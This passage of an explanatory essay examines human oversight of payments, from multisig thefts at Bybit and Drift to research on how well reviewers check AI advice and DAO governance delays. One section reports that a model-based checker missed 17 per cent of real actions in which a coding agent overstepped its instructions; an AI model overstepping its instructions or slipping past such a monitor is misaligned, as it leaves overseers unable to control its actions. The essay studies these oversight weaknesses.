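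1. One of the key holders proposes a transaction on Safe's website and signs it.
2. Safe's server passes it to the other key holders, who see it on their screens as pending.
3. Those who agree sign the same data, often with a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the private key off the computer.
4. Once there are enough signatures (three in Bybit's case), anyone can submit the transaction to the blockchain. The wallet's contract checks the signatures and executes it.

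The contract will execute only what the key holders signed, which ties their approval to the transaction far more tightly than the manager's email did. The weak point is that what their devices sign may not match what they read on the screen.

A multisig also lacks the importer's third role, the treasurer, who could notice an unfamiliar account number and ask about it before releasing the money. In a Safe wallet, nobody has a separate right to release a payment, because the signatures are enough.

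### How many signatures to require

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes it more likely that too few key holders will be available when the wallet needs them. Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 5 per cent chance of having the key stolen in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable on a given day, and all these events are independent. If the wallet requires three signatures, a thief needs at least three keys, and the chance of that in a year is

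10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 860. The terms are the chances that thieves steal exactly three, four and five keys, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five. The same formula with 0.10 in place of 0.05 gives the chance that three or more people are unreachable, which is 0.86 per cent, or about three days a year.

| Signatures required | Chance of theft in a year | Days a year with too few signers |
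|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Almost none |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 149 |

A fund that makes one payment a month could wait for four signatures, but a team that may have to stop an attack within minutes could not. A lost key is worse than an absent signer, because if all five signatures are required, losing one key freezes the money permanently.

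The theft column is only as good as the assumption of independence. Suppose all five people sign through the same website, and there is a 1 per cent chance a year that an attacker takes it over, shows everyone a harmless transaction and gets them all to sign a harmful one. The chance of theft with three signatures becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011,

nearly ten times as high as before. Requiring all five signatures would only reduce it to 0.010, and the wallet would be unusable for 149 days a year. It would be better to have the signers use different software.

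Shared software can also expose the keys themselves. Chainflip, a protocol for swapping assets between blockchains, divides the keys to its vaults among many computers run by different operators. It lost about $12.6 million in November 2026. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which draws on the protocol's own report, an attacker used a flaw in a networking library to extract key shares from the operators' machines. Dividing the keys gave little protection because the machines all had the same flaw.

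People can also fail together, because members of one team tend to trust the same outsiders and believe the same cover story. Someone who has fooled one of them is more likely to fool the next.

### Bybit, February 2025

On the night of 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether between two of the company's accounts. Half an hour later his chief financial officer called to say they had been hacked, according to a New York Times report carried in The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion.

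The signers approved a transaction that replaced the code controlling the wallet, without moving any ether. The attackers had written the new code and could then use it to empty the wallet. They had altered Safe's website through a developer's computer, and the altered site worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

A week after the theft, Bybit (2025) announced that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its systems, and that the attacker had used Safe's infrastructure to "totally deceive signers". This seems true, but it leaves out a check that Bybit controlled. The hardware wallets received the real transaction, and a signer who understood what they displayed could have refused to sign it.

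The false request would have been difficult to spot. Zhou complained afterwards that the display "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code", American Banker reported, and admitted that he hadn't checked it fully. Rivas and colleagues criticise the signers for trusting the website, but also show that the genuine and false requests look much alike on a signing screen. The most important difference was a field showing that the wallet would run another contract's code with its own authority. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of this kind in January, so even a signer who noticed the field had some reason to approve the request.

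The signers lacked a safeguard, an independent display that described the transaction in words. A message such as "This replaces the wallet's code" would have alarmed anyone who expected a transfer. The wallet's approval rule was also wrong for such a change, because it required the same three signatures as a routine payment even though the change altered the system's own rules. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler contract, limited to transfers, might have prevented the theft.

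### Drift, April 2026

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain for perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on a price. A five-member Security Council controlled the exchange's most powerful functions, and any two members could change the administrator immediately.

On Solana, a signed transaction normally expires within minutes unless somebody submits it. An optional feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely, which is useful for people who sign offline. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how attackers used this feature against Drift. By 23 March they apparently had approvals from two council members. On 27 March Drift replaced a member of the council, which happened to invalidate the old signatures, but by 30 March the attackers again had the two signatures they needed.

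The attackers used them on 1 April, about a minute after Drift had made a legitimate test withdrawal. Once they controlled the exchange, they made it accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, at a price they set, and relaxed the withdrawal limits. They then made 31 withdrawals of real assets over about 12 minutes.

Many reports put the loss at $285 million, a figure BlockSec calculated by adding up what went to the attacker's withdrawal account. Drift later listed 19 stolen tokens worth $295.7 million in total, and its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) uses $295.4 million. The loss was about half of the exchange's assets, according to *Op risk data*.

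The council members believed they were approving routine business. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) describes transactions that looked ordinary but contained hidden permission for administrative changes. Drift's first statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), referred more cautiously to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals".

A few days later, Drift (2026) published preliminary findings about how the attackers had gained its staff's trust. People posing as a trading firm had befriended staff at conferences over six months and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. They also shared software that may have infected two contributors' devices, so it isn't clear whether the signers accepted a misleading request or their computers showed them a false one. In June, Drift reported that the forensic firm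 Mandiant had conclusively attributed the theft to a North Korean group. Investigators had also blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft.

All the signers used cold wallets, which keep keys offline, according to Drift's statement in CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update*. But the attackers needed only two signatures, which they could get without the keys.

TRM Labs considers the lack of a timelock a critical weakness, since a delay before the new administrator took over would have given Drift a chance to stop the change. BlockSec also blames the approvals that never expired. In an invented example, each of five members has a 2 per cent chance a day of signing a deceptive request, independently of the others, and an attacker needs two approvals. If approvals lapse at the end of each day, the attacker must get both on the same day, and the chance of that happening within ten days is about 4 per cent.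 If approvals don't expire, the attacker can collect them on different days, and the chance rises to about 23 per cent.

Expiry makes this kind of attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The change of council on 27 March cancelled the attackers' approvals just as an expiry date would have, and the attackers obtained new ones within three days. It's also hard to know whether a third required signature would have saved Drift, because the attackers would have had to fool one more person and had already obtained the approvals they needed twice.

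### An independent display

For its relaunch, Drift plans to have every signer use a dedicated device and verify the transaction outside the main signing program. This would help against an attack like the one on Bybit, because the attackers would have to falsify two displays instead of one.

The second display must get its information from the data the device is about to sign. If it only repeats what the website shows, it will show the same false information. It should also use different software to interpret the data, since two screens that rely on the same faulty program will show the same error.

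Even an accurate display can be unhelpful. Ethereum has a standard that lets wallets show the fields of a request in readable form, but Rivas and colleagues point out that wallets can't use it to explain an instruction nested inside another, as in the Bybit request. Signers can compare a short fingerprint of the transaction on two devices to confirm that both refer to the same data, but the fingerprint doesn't show what the data will do. Signers also have to keep reading the display carefully through hundreds of routine transfers, which people are not very good at.

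### Simulation before signing

A simulation shows a transaction's results, so signers can check much of what it does without having to read its code. Bybit's signers expected ether to move from one account to another. A simulation of the data they actually signed would have shown that no ether moved and that the wallet's code changed.

Simulating a transaction before signing it helps only if the simulation uses the data sent to the hardware wallet. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, after infecting its developers' computers. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the screens displayed a legitimate transaction while the hardware wallets received a malicious one, and neither manual review nor simulation revealed the difference. A simulation of the displayed transaction would have found no problem because that transaction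 was legitimate.

Simulation results can also become outdated. If a transaction is simulated on Monday and the approval is still valid on Friday, the transaction may do something different because prices, balances or contract code have changed. Somebody who controls a contract that the transaction calls could change that contract in the meantime. Signers can reduce this risk by letting approvals expire quickly and repeating the simulation just before execution.

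### Delays and automatic checks

A delay on large transfers gives a company time to notice a theft before the money is gone, but the delay also has to cover changes of control. A delay based only on amount would not have caught the decisive transaction at Bybit or Drift, because those transactions changed Bybit's wallet and Drift's administrator rather than transferring money. At Bybit, the attackers' new code could also have ignored any delay written into the old code.

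A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the pending transaction. Bybit discovered its loss within half an hour, when the ether was already leaving. During a delay, no missing funds would have alerted the company, so someone would have had to examine the transaction somewhere other than the website that had just deceived its signers. Drift plans to combine its timelocks with real-time alerts for this reason. Delays also hold up honest transfers, which may frustrate customers waiting for large withdrawals.

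Rivas and colleagues also suggest a service that checks each transaction against preset policies. For example, a policy might let a wallet send ether only to three of the company's accounts. If the service checks only the transactions that the company submits, attackers can easily bypass it by submitting a signed transaction themselves, as Bybit's attackers did. To prevent this, the wallet's contract would have to require the service's signature in addition to those of the three people.

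This would give a program a veto over its human supervisors. Fatigue or trust in a friendly trading firm wouldn't affect its decisions, but anyone who could edit its policies could bypass it. The program could also stop working. If it were down on 1 per cent of days, the three-of-five wallet in the example would be stuck for nearly seven days a year instead of three.

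## How well human reviewers catch errors

The people who signed for Bybit and Drift had been deceived by attackers, but reviewers also approve mistakes that nobody has hidden. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watched the instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually reliable but failed to announce certain events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of those events, compared with about 97 per cent for students without it.

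People can also reject good advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who accepts bad advice and rejects good advice can leave a firm no better off than it would be with no reviewer.

Some studies compare how well people decide with and without a machine's advice. Others compare how well a person and a machine do together with how well the machine does alone, which is the relevant comparison for a firm that pays someone to approve an agent's payments.

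### Hiring and lending with AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They did sums for five minutes, then played a lending game in which each received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300 and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained models to predict applicants' scores on the sums and their repayments from a few personal details.

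In the second stage, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

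| Average result | No AI | With generic AI | Had they always followed it | With fair AI | Had they always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums the applicant completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The generic AI's advice could have raised the bankers' average by 10.7 units, but they gained only 0.7. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from about −1.6 to 3.0 units, so the true gain may well be zero. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the bankers chose the applicant it recommended only about 55 per cent of the time.

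The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and its advice shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

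The experiment probably overstates how much the professionals lost by ignoring the advice. The applicants came from the same pool of 528 people used to train the models, and the researchers had no separate group to test the models on. The professionals also received no feedback on their choices, so they could not find out that the advice was good. In interviews they asked for such feedback and for guidance on when to override a recommendation, both of which a bank could provide.

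### People and AI compared with either alone

The Joint Research Centre's result is fairly typical. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems. The researchers measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

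| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

If results are normally distributed, an effect size of g = +0.64 means that a randomly chosen result from people with AI beats one from people alone about 67 per cent of the time. With g = −0.23, a result from the combination beats one from either people alone or AI alone, whichever is better, about 44 per cent of the time.

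Two tasks from one of the experiments show why relative skill matters. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

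Results vary widely around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), gives little support for the hope that newer AI has solved the problem. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The −0.35 is also based on just 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

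Combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of a task. This suggests that a payment reviewer should check something the AI agent can't, for example by phoning the supplier, instead of repeating the agent's comparison of the invoice and the order.

Most of these experiments measure average performance, which is a poor guide to a payment reviewer's value. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten harmless payments and stops one $5 million theft makes the system less accurate but saves a lot of money. The meta-analyses are good evidence that review doesn't always help, but they can't show whether it prevents rare, large losses.

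### Information the model lacks

The best evidence that human adjustments can help comes from trade credit, where suppliers let business customers pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 such lenders with nearly 500,000 borrowers. Every lender received credit scores and recommended credit limits from an outside company's machine-learning model. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that let them raise or lower each recommended limit.

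Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Nearly all of the gain came from private companies without social media accounts. The model had little public information about these companies, and the lenders sometimes knew more. In one recorded comment, a borrower promised to pay because the lender had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

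Where many lenders competed for the same borrower, payment performance got worse for lenders with the slider. Their orders also rose much more, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

Costello and colleagues did not compare people with a machine working alone. Lenders without the slider could already depart from the model to some extent, and the average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62 per cent. The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, although a separate statistical method helped them to check the choice. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of lenders who had chosen their own methods.

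In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same details about each applicant. The professionals could add only their own weighing of those details, which was worse than the model's. The trade lenders, by contrast, could add facts. They could also concentrate on the borrowers they knew, which matters when the average lender has more than 7,000 borrowers.

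More recent work in finance supports this explanation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the records of a small-business lender whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, meaning facts that don't appear in standard data, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Discussion slides on the paper, published by the research network ABFER, give examples of soft information such as referrals, family support and a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit.

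Firms often send their most complicated cases to people, which may be a mistake if those people have no extra information. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which loans underwritten by an algorithm had 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than those underwritten by people. The algorithm and the human underwriters performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones.

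People may also be worse than AI at spotting fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compares human advisers with language models on investment scenarios. The advisers endorsed 13 to 14 per cent of the high-risk scenarios, and the models endorsed almost none. When an investor pressed for a favourable answer, the advisers withheld warnings in 16 to 26 per cent of high-risk cases, while the models rarely did. The models' advantage may be smaller in practice, because a written scenario contains the warning signs that a real fraudster would try to hide. Even so, a bank should probably require a second opinion before an employee dismisses an AI's fraud warning.

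How a firm instructs its reviewers can also matter. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to question the AI's recommendations.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest published figures on how often people approve agents' actions come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. In an engineering post in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests.

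Users can also switch on automatic approval of an AI agent's actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

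Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who has switched on automatic approval can't refuse a request, so they can object only by interrupting. People who distrust the agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group more trusting even if nobody's attitude changed.

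These rates come from coding and may not carry over to finance. A programmer can test a change before using it and usually undo it afterwards, while a blockchain payment is final. Programmers also often know the code better than payment reviewers know the supplier. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most of a decent agent's requests are harmless.

Anthropic responded to the 93 per cent figure by offering a mode in which a second model, rather than the user, checks requests. In the company's tests, this checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for users, so it isn't clear whether the checker is better or worse than the person it replaces.

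### Two harmful requests in a thousand

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment requests, of which two are harmful, and a reviewer sees them all. If she catches 60 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good ones, she will stop 1.2 harmful payments on average and about 20 good ones. The table compares her with three imaginary colleagues:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Decisions that are correct | Harmful requests caught, on average |
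|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 99.8% | 0 |
| Rejects 2% at random | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.04 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 2% of the rest | 97.9% | 97.9% | 1.2 |
| Never makes a mistake | 99.8% | 100% | 2 |

Approval rates don't show how well reviewers catch errors. A perfect reviewer approves almost as many payments as one who approves everything, and a careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of harmful payments has the same approval rate as one who rejects at random. Accuracy is more misleading, because the reviewer who never checks scores higher than the careful one. When there are two harmful payments, the careful reviewer lets at least one through 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), assuming she catches or misses each one independently.

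Reviewers would find it hard to keep catching 60 per cent of errors when there are so few. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. The harmful payments in the example are five times rarer than the rarest tools in the experiment.

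A high volume of requests makes this worse. If all 1,000 requests arrive in one eight-hour day, the reviewer has about 29 seconds for each, which is enough to read the amount and the name but not to open the contract. A queue also pressures her to approve, because every rejection requires an explanation and may bring a complaint, while an approval usually ends the matter.

More time helps a reviewer only if she can see the error in the request. Suppose half the harmful requests rest on forged invoices that match the payment details exactly. However long she compares the two, she can't catch more than half of the harmful ones. To catch the others, she needs information from outside the request, which she could get by calling a phone number already on file. The signers who relied on a falsified screen had the same problem.

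The machine's recommendation can also mislead a reviewer who would have decided correctly alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. They were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to between 20 and 45 per cent, with the most experienced doing best. The same review describes Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

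Reviewers may therefore become less careful as agents improve. Suppose an agent improves from ten harmful payment requests per thousand to two, and its reviewer's catch rate drops from 80 to 30 per cent because she has come to trust it. The harmful payments that get through fall from 2 per thousand requests to 1.4, so the system is somewhat safer. But the reviewer now stops only 0.6 harmful payments per thousand requests, down from 8, and the firm may still be relying on her as much as before.

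*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies, including making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, limiting their workload, and requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. If only rejections need a reason, approving is always less work. Recording a judgement first takes more time, so a firm might require it for large payments and for a random sample of the others.

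### Tests with planted errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding requests it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. Airports have done this for years with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and afterwards tells the screener that the image was a test. They also send testers through with hidden objects. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

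To test whether reviewers catch payment errors, someone outside the review team might change one digit of a supplier's account number or submit an invoice twice. The system must block the payment even if the reviewer approves it. For transactions that need several signatures, the team can run the test on a copy of the wallet that holds no money.

Ordinary records are a poor way to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If two requests per thousand are harmful, a firm would need 30,000 requests to get 60 harmful ones, and it would never learn about those that nobody discovered. Auditing a random sample of approvals can show whether reviewers opened the documents, but it rarely finds a missed error. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer approves about 979 requests, of which 0.8 are harmful on average, so a sample of 100 has about an 8 per cent chance of including one.

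By planting errors, the firm can estimate its reviewers' catch rate within weeks. If they catch 36 of 60, the measured rate is 60 per cent and the true rate is probably between 47 and 71 per cent, which is precise enough to set a limit with the review-cost rule. The firm should also report the rate for each type of error, because a team that catches every duplicate invoice but no altered account numbers could still score 60 per cent if 36 of the 60 planted errors were duplicates.

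Planting 20 errors among the 1,000 requests makes errors 11 times as common, and people find common errors more easily. The test may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch on days without planted ones. A firm can benefit from this effect by running the tests permanently, because reviewers who expect to find errors tend to keep looking. The tests take some of the reviewers' time, and some staff will resent them, especially if managers use the results to punish individuals.

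The tests also leave out errors that their designers didn't think of. It is easy to change a digit, but it takes much more work to pose as a trading firm and befriend the staff for six months, as Drift's attackers did.

### What review costs

Human review can cost much more than the software it supervises. In a column for The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB gives figures, attributed to the consulting firm McKinsey, for one bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, made up 20 to 25 per cent.

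The column names neither the bank nor the McKinsey publication, and doesn't explain what the overseers did or how many problems they caught. The figure is a second-hand report about one agent in customer service, which is quite different from payments.

Oversight's share of the cost can also be misleading. At the midpoints of these ranges, oversight costs about 3.2 times as much as tokens, so a conversation that uses 10 cents' worth of tokens needs 32 cents of human work. If token prices fell by 90 per cent, oversight's share would rise from about 73 to 91 per cent with no increase in human work.

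Firms want to cut review because halving the oversight would reduce the agent's variable costs by about 36 per cent, while halving the price of tokens would save only about 11 per cent. The saving appears in the next month's accounts, but the extra losses may not show up for years.

Reviewing fewer requests more thoroughly may save time and be safer. In an invented example, an automatic filter selects 50 of the 1,000 requests, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each needs about 17 hours, compared with 167 hours to give every request ten minutes. Harmful requests now make up 3.6 per cent of what she sees instead of 0.2 per cent. If she catches 80 per cent of them, the filter and reviewer together stop 72 per cent of all harmful requests, more than the 60 per cent she caught when she reviewed every request. The plan depends on the filter, because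 nobody will review the requests it leaves out, including the harmful ones. The firm should therefore plant errors among those requests too.

The Business Times column also argues that a firm may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. That is a fair reason to keep one, but the firm should not then count it as protection against errors.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

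Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that most rely on abilities people don't have. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen in 2019, people hired online predicted loan defaults and the behaviour of criminal defendants with an algorithm's help, but could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were.

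Green's second objection is that such rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not defend a faulty algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor then face less pressure to fix it. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

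An experiment at a European savings bank suggests that human involvement can reassure people without improving the product. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more often, which left them better off. But the researchers attribute the appeal of the banker's involvement mainly to the human touch rather than to a belief that it improved the advice. Customers would have lost money through the same trust if the advice had been bad.

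One objection to Green is that he generalises too far from weak reviewers. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) claims that his experiments with Chen "proved" that people cannot judge when to rely on AI, but a test of online workers cannot establish that much. The trade lenders knew their customers and set better limits than the model did for some of them. Green's proposal is compatible with this, since it would allow any form of oversight supported by evidence.

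The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but concludes that institutions should plan for this by putting checks on the overseers instead of giving up on human oversight. Joint Research Centre researchers similarly recommend monitoring the results of decisions made with AI and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

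A practical objection is that gathering evidence takes time, so an agency that must prove a reviewer's worth before using her could end up with no reviewer at all. This would be bad for a system that is already running, but less of a problem for a new one, because the agency can test the reviewers before launch.

Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by going elsewhere. Depositors can leave a lending protocol if its review is weak, but first they have to know that it is. Before letting an agent make payments on the grounds that people will approve each one, a protocol could publish how many planted errors those people caught. If the reviewers caught 36 of 60, depositors could ask for lower payment limits or withdraw their money.

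## Governance votes and waiting periods

A DAO's token holders decide by vote over several days, while a payment reviewer usually decides alone within minutes. After the vote, most protocols delay the change with a timelock in case the token holders have approved a bad one.

### From proposal to execution at Compound

Compound, a lending protocol on Ethereum, has a procedure that many other DAOs have copied. Compound describes the steps in its documentation:

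1. Anyone who holds, or has received by delegation, the votes of at least 25,000 COMP, the governance token, can submit a proposal.
2. A two-day review follows, after which the contract records how many votes each address has.
3. Voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and at least 400,000 votes are in favour.
4. The proposal waits in a timelock for two days, during which its author can still cancel it.
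5. Anyone can then start the transaction that executes it.

A Compound proposal takes at least a week to go through. The contract records each holder's voting power before voting opens, so nobody can swing the result by buying COMP on the last day. But someone who borrows tokens before voting power is recorded can still vote with them. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023), a study of votes that amend DeFi contracts, mentions an investor who allegedly did this at Compound, although his proposal failed.

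A large holder can also wait until the final hour to vote, leaving opponents no time to respond. ZKsync, a network linked to Ethereum, deals with this by extending the vote if a proposal reaches its quorum late, as ZK Nation's *Understanding the Voting Extension* explains. With a seven-day vote and a three-day extension, a proposal that reaches quorum on day six stays open until day nine.

At Compound, code executes whatever the token holders approve. Other DAOs vote on a separate website, which costs voters nothing, and rely on a multisig to carry out the result. At Convex, which votes this way, the signers can refuse to execute a winning proposal they consider harmful, according to Messias and colleagues. The signers therefore have, in effect, a veto over what the token holders approve.

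### Approval by silence at Lido

On Compound, a change takes effect only if enough holders vote for it. Lido, the staking protocol behind stETH, uses approval by silence for routine business such as paying grants. Its Easy Track system, introduced in 2021, lets certain committees and operators start a motion, which passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5 per cent of LDO, Lido's governance token, object. That is five million of the billion LDO. If a motion fails, its supporters can still take it to an ordinary vote.

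Approval by silence saves token holders a lot of voting, but a motion may pass only because nobody read it. Suppose ten holders each own enough LDO to block a motion alone, and each independently reads one motion in five. The chance that nobody reads a given motion is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If each relies on the others and reads only one in fifty, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Approval by silence is therefore safest when code limits what a motion can do. Easy Track has such limits, so an unread motion can waste a grant but can't replace a contract.

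Lido uses objections very differently for major decisions. LDO holders vote on the rules, but the ether at risk belongs to people who hold stETH and may own no LDO at all. Since mid-2025, a mechanism called Dual Governance has let these people delay decisions by locking their stETH in a contract. Once they have locked 1 per cent of all stETH, approved changes cannot take effect for at least five days. The delay increases with s, the percentage locked, until it reaches 45 days at 10 per cent:

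delay in days = 5 + 40 × (s − 1) / 9

If objectors have locked 4 per cent, for example, the delay is about 18 days. They can't reject a proposal, but if they keep more than 10 per cent locked for the full 45 days, Lido's DAO can't execute any change until they have left by exchanging their stETH for ether.

The same power can delay a useful repair. About nine million ether were staked through Lido when the system started, so the 1 per cent needed to cause a delay was roughly 90,000 ether, or $270 million at $3,000 each. Few people have that much, but anyone who does can delay a repair and later get the whole amount back.

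### Long enough to leave

Compound describes its timelock as a "time-delayed, opt-out" way to upgrade. A depositor who owns no COMP opts out by withdrawing her money. *OpenZeppelin Governor*, a guide from Tally, a company that runs a voting website, gives two days as the usual delay.

The delay protects a user only if

waiting period > time to notice + time to understand + time to leave.

With invented but realistic times, two days is enough for only one of these four depositors:

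| Depositor | Notice | Understand | Leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has alerts; the pool has money available | 1 hour | 5 hours | Minutes | About 6 hours |
| Checks once a week; the pool has money available | Up to 7 days | 5 hours | Minutes | Up to 7 days |
| Has alerts; borrowers have taken the whole pool | 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 days | About 6 days |
| Has alerts; must join a 20-day queue to withdraw staked ether | 1 hour | 5 hours | 20 days | About 20 days |

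A depositor who checks once a week has only a two-in-seven chance of checking during a two-day timelock. She could follow proposals from the start, but most people won't read every one that might pass.

Withdrawing money also takes longer when many depositors try at once. If a pool has lent out $80 million of its $100 million in deposits, only $20 million can be withdrawn immediately. If depositors want to withdraw $50 million, the slower ones have to wait for borrowers to repay $30 million. In February 2026, borrowers had 99.85 per cent of Aave's ether pool, which left almost nothing to withdraw. A protocol could base the delay for each change on the money available for withdrawal instead of always using two days, much as Lido's delay increases with the number of objectors.

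### Turnout and concentration

In most votes, holders use only a small share of the tokens. *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), from the protocol's newsletter, Compound Digest, reports four votes from that autumn. Holders voted with between 7 and 15 per cent of the 10 million COMP in each. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) collected 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs for *DAO-AI*. The median proposal had 145 voters, and a quarter had ten or fewer.

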